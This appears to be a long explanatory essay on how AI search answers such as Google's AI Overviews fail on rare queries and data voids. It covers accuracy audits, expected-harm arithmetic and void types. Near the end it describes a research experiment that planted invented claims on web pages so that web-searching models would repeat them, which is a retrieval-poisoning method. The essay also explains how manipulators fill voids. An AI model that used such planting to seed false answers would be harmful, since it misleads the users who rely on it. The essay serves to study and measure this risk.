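# Should rare query failures count more when a model serves a billion users?

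## Rare queries, data voids and Google's AI answers in May 2024

AI Overviews are short answers, written by a language model, that Google shows above its ordinary search results. In May 2024, at its annual developer conference, Google announced that it was bringing them to everyone in the United States. Within a couple of weeks, people were sharing screenshots of strange ones. One Overview repeated a joke as a serious answer to the question of how many rocks a person should eat. Another suggested using glue to make cheese stick to pizza.

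Systems like Google's AI answers now serve more than a billion people and are usually judged by their average accuracy. But some of their most harmful answers are to questions that few people ask and few reliable pages address. Whether good average accuracy is still enough to justify deployment is partly a statistical question and partly an ethical one, and the May 2024 episode is a convenient starting point for both.

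Liz Reid, the head of Google Search, gave the company's explanation in a post on Google's blog. She wrote that practically nobody had searched for "How many rocks should I eat?" before the screenshots spread, and that readers could check this on Google Trends, the company's public tool for seeing how often people search for a phrase. Hardly any web pages discuss the question seriously, but a satirical article had addressed it, and a geological software company had a copy of the article on its website. The Overview linked to that copy. The glue suggestion came from a discussion forum, where somebody had been sarcastic or was trolling.

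Reid also wrote that many of the screenshots were fake, including ones showing dangerous advice about leaving dogs in cars, smoking during pregnancy and depression, and that Google never produced those answers. Some of the odd searches, she added, seemed designed to make the system fail. Google has an obvious interest in this account, but outsiders could check its central claims that the rocks question was very rare and that the main source for the answer was satire.

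Before launch, Google had people try to make the feature fail (a practice called red-teaming), evaluated it on samples of typical user queries and tested it on a share of live search traffic. Reid reported that AI Overviews were about as accurate as featured snippets, an older feature that shows key information from a web page with a link. The post gives no accuracy rate for either. After the episode Google made more than a dozen changes, and those Reid listed mostly limit which queries the system answers or which sources it uses. Google improved its detection of nonsensical queries that should get no Overview, limited the use of satire and humor as sources, and reduced the use of forum posts and other user-written content where these could mislead. It also stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of query where they hadn't been helpful, and tightened the conditions for showing them on health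 questions.

To reassure readers, Google wrote near the end of the post that it had found a violation of its content policies on "less than one in every 7 million unique queries" that produced an Overview, or fewer than 0.15 per million.

The rate is very low, but it counts only policy violations, which Reid described as content that is potentially harmful, obscene or otherwise in breach. An answer can be plainly wrong without violating policy, and the post doesn't say whether the rocks and glue answers counted. The rate is also measured over unique queries. If a million people search for the weather and one person asks about eating rocks, there have been a million and one searches but only two unique queries. The rate therefore gives the rare question as much weight as the common one, which is to Google's credit because it keeps common queries from outweighing the rest. Its weakness is that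 it includes only violations that were found. Reid mentions monitoring feedback and external reports, but does not say how many Overviews anybody examined. A bad answer to a question that one person asks once may never be reported.

### How a web-searching model writes an answer

A web-searching model is a language model that retrieves web pages and writes its answer from them. Google's AI Overviews work this way, and so does ChatGPT when it searches the web.

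The first step is to decide whether to search or, in Google's case, whether to show an Overview. Adam Fry, who leads the consumer version of ChatGPT at OpenAI, says ChatGPT searches the web when a question about people, places or things needs current information, and for many questions about money or health (quoted in Schwartz, 2026, *ChatGPT Is At 20% Of Google Search Volume*). A search engine then ranks the pages in its index and returns the ones that best match the query. The language model uses the text of the top pages to write an answer of a few sentences or paragraphs, which the product displays with links to the pages.

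The retrieval step is meant to prevent hallucination, the researchers' term for the fluent but baseless statements a language model can produce when it answers from its training alone. Reid argued that Overviews generally avoid this because Google built them to show only information that top web results support, and that their errors usually come from misinterpreting a query, misinterpreting the wording of a web page, or a shortage of good pages on the subject.

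The rocks answer had the required support from a top web result, but that safeguard didn't prevent the error. The top result is only the best match among the pages that exist, so if just one page deals with a question, it comes first whatever its quality. The requirement doesn't test whether the page is any good, so the system needs another check to detect jokes.

### Data voids

Reid called this situation a data void, a term that was by then several years old. A data void is a search term or question for which little or no reliable material exists online. Someone who searches for it gets whatever is there, which may be irrelevant, a joke, or written to mislead.

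Michael Golebiewski, a project manager at Microsoft's search engine Bing, coined the term "data void". The researcher danah boyd recalls in Data & Society's *Making Sense of Data Voids* (2024) that in 2016 the two of them were watching people pick search terms that hardly anyone used and fill the results with their own material. Golebiewski was worried about conspiracy theorists, supplement sellers and hate groups, who were using the method to win attention, money and converts. *Data Voids* (Golebiewski and boyd, 2018) defined the voids as search terms for which the relevant data is "limited, non-existent, or deeply problematic" and sorted them into five kinds. Google prefers "information gap", which boyd attributes to a reluctance to use a Microsoft employee's coinage, though Reid's post uses both terms.

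The original worry about data voids was manipulation, but the rocks answer involved none. Nobody wrote the satirical article to capture a search term, and the software company presumably wasn't trying to fool anyone. The lack of information on the subject was enough to produce the answer, partly because of a design choice that boyd describes. In the 2010s, designers built search engines to always return something, and the engines showed no notice when there was too little information on a subject. A web-searching model that works the same way will write a confident paragraph from whatever the search returned.

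### Common and rare queries

How much this matters depends on how many searches are like the one about rocks. The query distribution, which is how often real users ask each possible query, is very uneven. Enormous numbers of people type the same few queries. The most popular search term is "YouTube", boyd notes, because people type the name into the search box rather than the address bar, and "weather" is another favorite. The long tail is the vast number of different queries that very few people ask. Each makes up a negligible share of traffic, but their combined share is not negligible.

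Google has said for years that about 15% of the searches it receives each day are ones it has never seen before. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Not New* (2022), the figure was 25% in 2007 and had fallen to 15% by 2013. Google has given the same figure every time since, most recently when John Mueller repeated it at an event in New York, as reported in Search Engine Journal's *Google Revisits 15% Unseen Queries Statistic In Context Of AI Search*. A round figure that has stayed the same for so long is probably rough. It also understates the share of rare queries, since a query that three people have typed in the past decade is rare but not new.

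Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, or nearly 14 billion a day, according to Search Engine Land's *Google now sees more than 5 trillion searches per year*. If 15% of those are new, Google receives about 2 billion searches a day that nobody has made before. The company's advance tests can include similar queries, but not those exact ones. At the ceiling from Reid's post, one violation in 7 million, the new searches would produce just under 300 violations a day. This upper limit assumes that every new query gets an Overview and that the 2024 rate still holds. On most days, the number of violations Google would find on new queries may be far smaller.

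AI answers probably handle a larger share of rare queries than search as a whole does. A person who types "YouTube" wants the website and doesn't need an AI answer. Google introduced Overviews for more complicated questions that used to take several searches, and people have responded by asking longer ones. Kanchwala, in *'Google's AI Push Is Lifting Search'*, reports from Alphabet's results for the third quarter of 2026 that queries in AI Mode, a conversational version of Google Search, are about three times as long as traditional searches. The more words and personal detail a question contains, the less likely it is that anyone else has asked it in the same form. A long question isn't necessarily a data void, though, because many unusual wordings lead to well-covered subjects, and a search engine that understands the wording will find the good pages.

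### How many people use these systems

AI Overviews have the largest audience of any product of this type. In May 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2026), said in *I/O 2026* that they had more than 2.5 billion monthly users and that another product, AI Mode, had over 1 billion. Google has since combined the two into a single search experience, as Pichai (2026) told investors in July in *Q2 2026 earnings call*. Google's separate chatbot, the Gemini app, passed 1 billion monthly users in the autumn, according to Rijo (2026) in *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*.

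ChatGPT has about 1.2 billion users a week, according to Fry, who gave that number in early November 2026 and said it had been 1 billion two months before. Fry also put ChatGPT's volume of "search-like queries" at roughly a fifth of Google's. Based on Google's 5 trillion searches a year, that would mean roughly a trillion web searches a year through ChatGPT, or 2.7 billion a day. The comparison is less reliable than the user count. Schwartz found it surprising, given that Google reports record search volume, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's* notes that OpenAI has not explained how it compared the two.

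These counts shouldn't be added up, because the audiences overlap and some counts are monthly while others are weekly. The order of magnitude is enough here. At billions of queries a day, an event that occurs once in a million queries happens thousands of times a day.

### Failure rate, severity and expected harm

The total harm from failures depends on how severe they are as well as how many there are. The failure rate is the share of answers to a stated set of queries that are wrong or harmful. The set has to be stated because, as with Google's unique queries, a different set can give a very different rate. Severity is how much harm a failure does. It is low for a wrong answer about the year a film came out, but can be very high for a wrong answer about whether two medicines are safe together. The rocks answer was a failure on a very rare query, and its severity was modest because most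 adults would laugh at it.

Expected harm puts these together. For each possible query q, let p(q) be its share of all searches, f(q) the probability that the answer is bad, and s(q) the severity if it is. Then, summing over all queries:

failure rate over all searches = Σ p(q) × f(q)

expected harm per search = Σ p(q) × f(q) × s(q)

In both sums, a query that few people ask has a small p(q), so it contributes little unless another factor in its term is large.

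Suppose, as an invented example, that a system answers a million questions a day. It fails on 1% of the 990,000 common questions and 20% of the 10,000 rare ones, so it gives 9,900 bad answers to common questions and 2,000 to rare ones. The overall failure rate is only 1.19%, and rare questions account for about 17% of the failures. Now suppose that a failure on a common question does one unit of harm on average and a failure on a rare question does 50, perhaps because rare questions are more often about unusual illnesses. The common failures then do 9,900 units of harm a day and the rare ones do 100,000, which is about 91% of the total.

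The 1.19% error rate alone doesn't show this. When people say that rare failures should count for more, they may first mean that these failures should count for more than their share of the error rate. On the numbers above, they should. This follows from simple arithmetic and needs no special moral view about rarity, but it does require the severities to differ. If a rare failure had done the same one unit of harm as a common one, rare questions would have accounted for 17% of both the failures and the harm, and the error rate would have been a fair guide. So the first claim depends on which queries fail and what happens to the people who asked them.

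The second claim is more demanding. Suppose a correct calculation, which already accounts for severity, finds that rare failures do 100,000 units of harm. The second claim is that those units should count for more than 100,000 units spread thinly over common questions. Someone might believe this because the harm falls heavily on a few people, or because a single system gives the same bad answer to everyone who asks. Someone who thinks harms simply add up will reject this claim but can still fully accept the first.

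If a system serves a billion users, should its rare failures count for more than their share of the error rate, and should they count for more than their expected harm?

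## What an average accuracy score can and cannot justify

After researchers found that Google's AI Overviews sometimes lend support to conspiracy theories, a Google spokesperson replied in September 2026 that the "vast majority provide accurate information" (Kasianenko, Nagappa and Gardam, 2026, *Google's AI overviews reinforce some conspiracy theories*).

That is very likely true, and it counts for something. A feature that gives billions of people mostly correct answers saves them a great deal of time. But getting from "most answers are accurate" to "it is right to deploy this" takes a few more steps:

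1. The queries in the test resemble the ones people really ask.
2. The answers are better than what users would otherwise get.
3. The failures are all about equally bad.
4. So the system does more good than harm.

All three premises are roughly true for a spelling checker but less reliable for a system that will answer almost any question from almost anyone.

### Do the test queries resemble real ones?

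The best-known accuracy figure for AI Overviews comes from Oumi, an AI startup that tested them for The New York Times. Oumi ran 4,326 searches in October 2025 and again in February 2026, using SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that OpenAI wrote to measure the accuracy of language models. According to the Times story, which also ran as the Miami Herald's *How accurate are Google's AI overviews?*, the Overviews were right 85% of the time in October, when they ran on Google's Gemini 2, and 91% in February, after an upgrade to Gemini 3. Google has released newer models since, so the current figure may well be higher.

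The 91% is based on 1,609 answers rather than 4,326. Webb (2026), in *Oumi's Study Finds 50% of AI Overviews Untrustworthy*, explains that Oumi could only assess Overviews whose citations all pointed to specific passages its software could find. GPT-5, a language model, compared each assessed Overview with the known answer, and people checked small samples of its verdicts by hand. Only 158 queries had usable Overviews in both rounds, and accuracy on those rose from 89% to 94%. The improvement is plausible, but it amounts to about eight fewer wrong answers.

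Google said the study had "serious holes", objecting that SimpleQA contains errors and that its questions aren't what people search for. SimpleQA's errors probably don't matter much. Google prefers a corrected version with about a quarter of the questions, and Webb replies that Gemini models score within about three percentage points on both versions. A three-point difference is large when the error rate is 9%, but it would still leave an error rate of several percent.

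The objection about the questions is stronger. OpenAI kept only questions that at least one AI model had failed, and designed the test for models without internet access, as The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds* points out. One question asks when Bob Marley's home became a museum. Very few people need to know this, and a set of such questions can't give the error rate across all the searches people make on Google. The rate on typical searches may be lower. But Google gave no figure for its "vast majority" claim, so outsiders can't check the rate on real traffic.

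A second test used queries that people had typed. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected trending searches from Google Trends in 19 subject categories over 40 days in March and April 2026, and ran 55,393 searches. An Overview appeared on 13.7% of them. Trending searches don't come with an answer key, so the researchers measured whether the pages an Overview cited supported what it said, rather than whether it was accurate. They had a language model split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each one with the full text of the cited pages. Two people rechecked 100 verdicts and agreed with 98.

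The cited pages did not support 11.0% of the claims. No cited page mentioned 7.0% of the claims, and a cited page contradicted another 2.7%. For the remaining unsupported claims, the cited pages disagreed with each other. The unsupported claims were unevenly distributed across the Overviews. About 42% of the Overviews had none, while 64 Overviews had no supported claims.

An unsupported claim may still be true, and the answer about eating rocks was false even though it was supported. The 11% also includes some measurement errors. The researchers' software didn't read social media or video pages, and the figure would fall to about 5.3% if those pages supported every claim they might have. Some weather reports had changed by the time the software read them.

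Only weeks earlier, Oumi had found that the cited sources supported just 67% of the same product's claims. The two teams used different queries, and Oumi checked only the cited passages while Xu and colleagues checked whole pages. The unsupported share is therefore either a ninth or a third, depending on the queries and the definition of support.

Trending searches aren't typical of real traffic either. Just over half of the sample was about sports, and only 0.5% was about health. More importantly, Google Trends lists searches that many people are making, so a query that one person makes once can't appear. The researchers acknowledge that they may have missed the long tail. SimpleQA also misses data voids, because every question on it needs a known correct answer, which is hard to find when there are no reliable pages on a subject. Both tests therefore leave out most of the queries for which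 a web-searching model has the least information to use.

### Tens of millions of errors an hour

The Times story also reported a more alarming figure, tens of millions of wrong answers every hour, based on 5 trillion searches a year and a 9% error rate. Five trillion searches a year is about 570 million an hour, and 9% of that is about 51 million. TechSpot rounded the error rate up to one in ten and arrived at more than 57 million.

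This assumes that every search produces an Overview, which is far from true. If the 13.7% from the audit of trending searches holds in general, Google shows about 78 million Overviews an hour. At a 9% error rate, about 7 million of those would be wrong, making the headline figure about seven times too high. Chandler (2026), in *Google's AI Overviews Produce Hundreds of Millions of Inaccurate Answers Every Day*, gives a total of up to 225 billion false summaries a year, or about 26 million an hour. At the same error rate, that would require an Overview on half of all searches.

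Seven million an hour is still nearly 2,000 a second, but the estimate isn't reliable because it combines an error rate from one set of queries with an activation rate from a very different set. Every SimpleQA query is a question, while only about 8% of the trending searches were. Xu and colleagues found Overviews on 64.7% of questions and 9.5% of everything else, so if questions make up a larger share of real users' searches, Google shows more Overviews than 13.7% implies. If those questions are easier than SimpleQA's, a smaller share of the Overviews is wrong. The first error would make the estimate too low and the second would make it too high, and it isn't clear which is larger.

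The audit supports the suspicion that AI answers appear disproportionately on rare searches. An Overview appeared on 3.4% of two-word searches but on 58.1% of searches with six or more words.

Even with a perfect count of errors, we would know little about the harm they cause. The published examples are mostly trivial. Google's Overview said the Bob Marley museum opened in 1987, but it opened in 1986. According to Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews*, another gave the right age at death for a man named Dick Drago but the wrong date. Seven million mistakes like these every hour might do less harm than a few hundred wrong answers about drug doses.

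### Right once and right every time

The same query can also produce a correct Overview now and a wrong one seconds later, as the Miami Herald notes. If a test records only one answer per question, a correct answer doesn't show that the question is safe. The question may still have a high per-query failure probability, which is the chance of a bad answer each time someone asks it.

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google (2026), measures how much this matters for simple tasks. It has 544 prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. A model passes a family only if it answers all four prompts correctly on four attempts each, or 16 out of 16, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's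 First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

The best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% of prompts right on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when every answer in a family had to be right. All five could solve every family when given several attempts, so their lower score came from inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

The drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent and evenly spread, it would get 16 out of 16 in only about 61% of families. The actual figure was much higher, so the errors must have been concentrated in certain families. A single-try score of 97% can come from a 3% risk of error on every question, or from no risk on most questions and a serious risk on a few, and these results look more like the second case.

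The scores don't carry over to web search. The researchers chose starting prompts that at least one model had failed, and the models had no access to the web. According to Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, 316 of the 544 prompts include an image, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The human raters also made mistakes, averaging 90.8% on a single attempt, according to Faisal.

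The single-try average is still the right number for counting failures. If a model answers 3% of questions wrong on average and a thousand people each ask one, about 30 of them get a wrong answer, whether or not the failures cluster. But some questions are more dangerous to get wrong than others, so if the failures are concentrated, it is important to know which questions they affect.

### Better than what users would otherwise get?

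Neither Oumi nor the audit of trending searches compared the accuracy of Overviews with that of what people would have learned from ordinary results. The Decoder calls this the real question, since websites are often wrong too. An accuracy of 91% is an improvement if users would otherwise have been right 80% of the time, but a decline if they would have been right 95% of the time.

Xu and colleagues compared the sources behind Overviews and ordinary results, but not the answers. They scored websites from 0 to 1 using expert and public ratings of credibility. The pages that Overviews cited averaged 0.73, while all the links on the first page of ordinary results averaged 0.61. Half of those ordinary links went to social media and similar sites, compared with 14% of the Overviews' citations. This is good evidence for Google, but people pay most attention to the top of the page, and the first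 three ordinary results scored slightly higher than the Overviews' sources. The comparison also leaves out the many sites that had no rating. The researchers found that the credibility of an Overview's sources was largely independent of how faithfully it summarized them.

There are individual cases on both sides. A Toronto man who asked Google when the wrestler Hulk Hogan had died got an Overview that said there were no credible reports of his death. Directly below it was a newspaper headline about the death, so he would have been better off with only the ordinary results. In their research on conspiracy theories, Kasianenko and colleagues found that 12.5% of the Overviews about "15-minute cities", an urban planning idea, presented false claims as one side of a legitimate debate, but the ordinary results included YouTube videos and Facebook posts promoting the same theories.

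How much people gain from Overviews is also unclear. Xu and colleagues cite a randomized field experiment in which Overviews reduced clicks on ordinary results by 38% without making users any more satisfied. Satisfaction doesn't measure accuracy, and someone who got the same answer faster may have benefited in a way that a survey doesn't capture. Still, if the benefit per search is small, less harm would outweigh it.

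How Overviews compare with ordinary search could easily differ between common and rare queries. Thousands of pages cover a common question, and a summary of the best ones is probably better than whatever link a hurried person would have opened. In a data void, the ordinary results are poor as well, but a reader who sees a list of links can notice that the only relevant one leads to a humor site. Overviews could therefore be better than ordinary search on average and still leave people worse off when their questions fall into data voids.

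### Are the failures about equally bad?

A wrong museum date does far less harm than a wrong drug dose, so it is false to assume that all errors are equally harmful. Researchers can narrow the range of harm by testing a single high-stakes subject, as Hu, Baumann and colleagues did in *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* with 1,508 real queries about baby care and pregnancy. But some questions about babies are still much more dangerous to get wrong than others.

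The argument holds even if some failures are worse than others, provided that failures are no more likely on the queries where they would do more harm. In that case, multiplying the average failure rate by the average severity gives the right total, however much severity varies.

This follows from a standard identity. As before, p(q) is a query's share of searches, f(q) its failure probability and s(q) its severity. Write F for the mean failure rate, Σ p(q) × f(q), and S for the mean severity, Σ p(q) × s(q). Then:

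expected harm = F × S + covariance

covariance = Σ p(q) × (f(q) − F) × (s(q) − S)

Multiplying out the brackets in the second line gives Σ p(q) × f(q) × s(q) − F × S. The first term is expected harm, which proves the identity.

The covariance is positive if the queries that fail more often tend to be the ones where failure is worse, negative if they tend to be the ones where failure is milder, and zero if there is no such tendency. S is the mean severity over all queries, including those the system answers correctly, so it measures how bad a failure would be on an average search. The mean severity of the failures that actually happen is a different number, and multiplying it by F gives expected harm exactly. An accuracy test doesn't provide that number, because someone has to look at the failures and judge how bad they are.

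Some evidence suggests that the covariance is negative for AI Overviews, meaning that errors are less common where they would do more harm. In the audit of trending searches, health claims were supported most often, at 94.8%, with politics and science close behind. Xu and colleagues suggest that Google may apply stricter standards where errors are more dangerous. If Google succeeds at this, an average error rate overstates the harm.

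I doubt this settles it. Only 74 of the Overviews in the audit were about health, and all of them answered trending queries. Overviews could fail rarely on health questions overall but often on obscure ones, which may also be more dangerous. The conspiracy research also suggests that Overviews fail more on obscure queries, though not that those failures are more severe. Overviews handled "chemtrails", a theory from the 1990s, better than the newer theories about 15-minute cities, and queries about lesser-known versions of a theory produced notably different summaries. If vulnerable people also ask more of the poorly covered questions, the covariance could be positive and large.

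### A billion answers a day

In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, a system answers a billion queries a day. Ordinary queries make up 99.9% of them and fail 0.5% of the time, with a severity of 1. The other 0.1% are data-void queries, which fail 30% of the time, with a severity of 100.

| | Answers a day | Failure rate | Failures | Severity | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary queries | 999,000,000 | 0.5% | 4,995,000 | 1 | 4,995,000 |
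| Data-void queries | 1,000,000 | 30% | 300,000 | 100 | 30,000,000 |
| All queries | 1,000,000,000 | 0.53% | 5,295,000 | | 34,995,000 |

The system scores well on average, with 99.47% accuracy. But void queries, which make up 0.1% of traffic and about 6% of failures, account for about 86% of the harm.

Suppose an analyst tries to account for varying severity by multiplying the mean failure rate, 0.005295, by the mean severity, 1.099. The product is about 0.0058 units of harm per answer, or 5.8 million a day. The true figure is about 35 million, six times as much. The difference of 29 million comes from the covariance between failure rate and severity, which the product of the means leaves out.

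An analyst who leaves out the covariance can underestimate the harm by a lot here but can't overestimate it by much, because a rare group of queries adds little to either mean. If the void queries never failed, the covariance would be negative, and multiplying the means would overstate the harm by only about 10%.

The result depends on the severity of 100, which is a guess. At a severity of 10, the void queries would account for about 38% of the harm, and at about 17, half. No accuracy test can establish whether real data-void failures are 17 times as bad as ordinary ones.

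The choice of measure also affects what engineers work on. Cutting the failure rate on ordinary queries from 0.5% to 0.4% would raise accuracy from 99.47% to 99.57% and reduce harm by about 3%. Halving the failure rate on void queries would reduce harm by about 43% but raise accuracy by less than 0.02 percentage points, which a test might not detect. A team that judged its work by average accuracy would choose the first improvement.

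The system may still do more good than harm. Suppose each correct answer is worth a tenth of a unit more than what the user would have found otherwise. The correct answers are then worth about 99 million units a day, well above the 35 million units of harm, so the conclusion drawn from the average is true. But correct answers to void queries contribute only 70,000 of those units, while wrong answers to them do 30 million units of harm. A good total can justify having the system without justifying its answers to void queries, which it could decline to answer.

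The calculation gives no special weight to rarity. If void queries were twice as common and everything else stayed the same, they would do twice as much harm. They make up 6% of the failures but already account for 86% of the expected harm. Someone who wants them to count for more than that, perhaps by using a different deployment rule, needs a further argument.

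## How data voids make AI answers fail

In the example of a system that answers a billion queries a day, the figures for void queries, 0.1% of traffic and a 30% failure rate, were invented. Researchers have measured similar quantities, but their results are hard to apply without knowing which kind of void they studied, because the term covers several situations that have little in common except a shortage of good pages.

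### Five kinds of void

Golebiewski and boyd listed three kinds of void in 2018 and expanded the list to five in 2019.

The most dramatic data voids come with breaking news. In November 2017 a gunman attacked a church in Sutherland Springs, a small Texas town that hardly anyone had searched for before. For the first few hours, almost nothing reliable about the town or the attacker was online. People on several forums agreed to spread a false story that the gunman belonged to Antifa, the left-wing anti-fascist movement, and posted it on Twitter and Reddit. According to Nieman Lab's *Watch your language* (2019), they knew that search engines promote posts from those sites when nothing else is available. Newsweek then ran a headline that attributed the claim to far-right media, but search engines cut off the attribution.

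A strategic new term is a phrase that manipulators coin and surround with their own pages before they bring it to public attention. The best-known case is "crisis actors", which conspiracy theorists use to claim that victims of mass shootings are performers. They had been publishing material about it for years before the Parkland school shooting in 2018. Afterwards, CNN's Anderson Cooper asked David Hogg, a student at the school, about the theory so that Hogg could deny it. The coverage made more people search for the phrase, and they mostly found the conspiracy theorists' material because major news organizations had hardly used the phrase before.

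Outdated terms cause trouble because people keep searching for them after most writers have stopped using them. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (Guerra, Jobe and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "social justice". Activists and institutions used to write much of the material about it, but hostile writers who mock "social justice warriors" replaced them. Search engines favor recent pages, so the hostile ones became more prominent in search results.

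With fragmented concepts, the pages exist, but people who search for the same thing in different words see different ones. In the summer of 2018, searches for "Vatican sexual abuse" and "Vatican pedophiles" returned separate sets of pages with different political slants, although both searches concerned the same scandal.

Problematic queries are disturbing or loaded questions, such as "did the Holocaust happen?" Historians have written extensively about the Holocaust, but few had reason to write a page that answers that question in those words, whereas Holocaust deniers did.

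The categories overlap. Guerra and colleagues treat "black on white crime" as a strategic new term, while Golebiewski and boyd first listed it among problematic search terms. Golebiewski and boyd thought search engines could deal with problematic queries and outdated terms much more easily than with new terms or breaking news. That makes sense, because engineers can list known bad queries but can't predict which towns will have a tragedy next year.

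The question about eating rocks doesn't fit any of the five, because the list describes voids that manipulators can exploit. It is more like another of Golebiewski and boyd's examples, Harrold-Oklaunion, a Texas community of roughly 500 people. In 2018 a search for the name returned mostly pages that weather, property and directory services generate automatically for every town in the country. Bing received so few searches for it in February of that year that the two researchers suspected they had made most of them. They think most voids are harmless until something makes many people search for them.

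### Queries that only look like voids

A query can be extremely rare without hitting a data void. Only one person may ask on a given day whether a certain village pharmacy opens on Easter Monday, and perhaps only one page on the web has the answer, but that page is enough if it belongs to the pharmacy.

A random string of letters matches no pages. In *Data Void Exploits*, Mannino, Garcia and colleagues treat such strings as voids without consequences. A search engine that finds nothing can't mislead anyone. A language model might still invent an answer, but its developers can tell it not to answer when a search returns nothing. That rule doesn't help in a dangerous void, where the search does return something.

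Data voids are most easily confused with rare facts that a model never learned. BrowseComp, a set of hard questions that require a web search, is full of such facts. A typical question might be which soccer match from the early 1990s had a Brazilian referee, two yellow cards for each team and a substitution for an injury in the first 25 minutes. Guerra and colleagues used BrowseComp in a side experiment as a stand-in for void queries, because a model is unlikely to have such facts in its training data. But each BrowseComp question comes with a list of web pages that contain the information needed to answer it, so a model that would probably get the match wrong from training alone can get it right by searching well. In a data void, searching brings in the bad page, whereas a model without web access might have answered that it didn't recognize the term.

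Whether a question falls into a void also depends on what the system can read. In her retrospective for Data & Society, boyd notes that a lot of knowledge isn't online in a form that machines can read, and search engines can't account for what they don't have. AI answers may add a further gap. The New Jersey Institute of Technology's *Data scientists say it's not you, it's Google* reports that its researchers examined more than 14,000 search results and found that Google's AI summaries left out information from better sources that block some of Google's AI crawlers. The AI Overview could therefore cover a question poorly even when the links below it cover it well.

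### Voids that millions of people search for

Rare queries often lack reliable material, since people write less about things that few others want to know. But when news breaks, a query can become popular before reliable material exists. Golebiewski and boyd's chart of searches for "Sutherland Springs" shows very few before the shooting, a huge spike, and very few again some weeks later. During the first hours of the spike, the query was popular but still a data void.

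*How to detect information voids using longitudinal data* compares how much people publish on a subject with how much they look for it, and places the subject in one of five states that range from void to overabundance. Its test case, COVID-19 vaccines, was a well-known subject that still had voids, and those voids coincided with less credible content.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that people search for a town's name ten times a day until a disaster there brings 5 million searches in one day. Two million of these come before any reliable report appears, and AI answers to them fail 40% of the time. The other 3 million come later and fail 1% of the time. That makes 800,000 early failures and 30,000 late ones. An average weighted by traffic counts all of them if it covers that day. A test drawn from the previous week's searches would include the town's name only by chance, and even then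 it would count as a rare query.

An average is the right tool for measuring failures in breaking-news voids, but the tester has to use it at the right time. These failures don't show that averages neglect rare queries.

Voids also close at very different speeds. News coverage of a mass shooting arrives within hours, but Mannino and colleagues found that search rankings for the name Nellie Ohr took about two years to settle. Her name appeared in 2017 in a conspiracy theory about the investigation into Donald Trump's links with Russia. Pages promoting the theory came first and dominated the results. Pages debunking it rose later, most strongly when large news organizations took up the subject.

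### From a few bad pages to a confident answer

When somebody asks about a topic in a data void, a web-searching model is likely to search, because its training data contain little or nothing on the subject. The search finds only one page or a handful, and the best match is often a page that uses the same unusual phrase as the question, a match that someone has arranged if the void is manipulated.

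When a model turns search results into a written answer, it removes information about the sources. A reader who searches for a little-known diet supplement might see the maker's site, two forum posts and a blog, with no hospital or newspaper. A model that reads the same four pages can produce three fluent sentences with links, in the same style it would use for aspirin. Guerra and colleagues argue that this makes a data void more dangerous in an AI answer than in a list of links.

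The argument is reasonable, but the experiment didn't test it because it had no human readers. A list of links doesn't always protect people. Dylann Roof, who murdered nine people at a church in Charleston in 2015, wrote that typing "black on white crime" into Google had changed him. The first site he opened belonged to a white supremacist group, and the other links on the page did not put him off. A model could also do better than a list by comparing the pages it has read and stating that only one company makes this claim and no medical source mentions the product, which many readers wouldn't work out for themselves.

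Whether models write such things depends on how developers build and train them. Checking that the cited pages support the answer won't push developers to make models that do, because the typical data-void failure passes that check, as the rocks answer did. Xu and colleagues' count of unsupported claims therefore leaves out such failures.

### How many searches lead to voids?

Google has tried to warn people about some voids with banners. It introduced one in 2020 for searches where nothing matches well, one in 2021 for results that are changing quickly, and one in 2022 for searches where its systems lack confidence in the overall quality of the results. To estimate how common voids are, Robertson, Williams and colleagues ran 1.4 million different queries in October 2023, March 2024 and September 2024 and used the banners as a measure (*Data Voids and Warning Banners on Google Search*, 2025).

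About 1% of the queries produced a banner in each round. Nearly all were banners for poor matches, which appeared mostly on long queries. The low-quality banner, which is closest to what people usually mean by a data void, appeared on 0.021% of queries (301) in the first round, 0.015% in the second, and none in the third. The query "vril lizards droning process", which leads to sites about mythical parasitic lizards, produced this banner in the first two rounds but not the third.

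Google seems to have dropped the low-quality banner in August 2024, although the results had barely changed. The average quality score of the websites rose from 0.782 to 0.792 over the year, on a scale from 0 to 1, and many queries that used to get a banner still returned poor sites.

Google's banner had missed most data voids anyway. Robertson and colleagues trained a neural network to predict where the banner would appear, then used the network to look for similar result pages without one. They classified 0.44% to 1.16% of all result pages as low-quality data voids, 29 to 58 times as many as Google had marked. A simpler method, which counted every result page whose websites scored below a cutoff, gave 0.63% to 0.83%.

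The agreement between the two methods is encouraging but not decisive. The network learned from Google's banners, which were inconsistent. When the researchers repeated the 301 queries every few hours, an average of 3.2% of those with a banner had lost it by the next search. Both methods also rely on the reputation of whole websites, so they would probably miss a joke on a respectable software company's site.

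A bigger difficulty is that Robertson and colleagues collected the queries from search directives, in this case social media posts urging people to search for a particular phrase. Earlier research had found that such messages can lead people to low-quality voids, so 0.44% to 1.16% is probably too high for ordinary traffic. But the queries were mostly in English, and voids may be more common in languages with fewer web pages. The figure is also a share of distinct queries, not of searches, so although it is roughly four to twelve times the 0.1% in the invented example, it doesn't show that 0.1% would be too low for real searches.

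### An experiment with planted pages

Robertson and colleagues studied search results, and their data end in 2024. The best evidence on AI answers is the experiment Guerra and colleagues published in October 2026.

The researchers made up 90 harmless false claims and kept 56, which covered Golebiewski and boyd's five kinds of data void and the fields of business, health, law, politics and technology. One claim was that small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow are always red. They dropped an invented medical regimen in case someone outside the study found and followed it. To check that each subject was a void, they had ChatGPT search for it. For most kinds of void, they kept only subjects on which it found little or nothing. They then published one web page for each claim.

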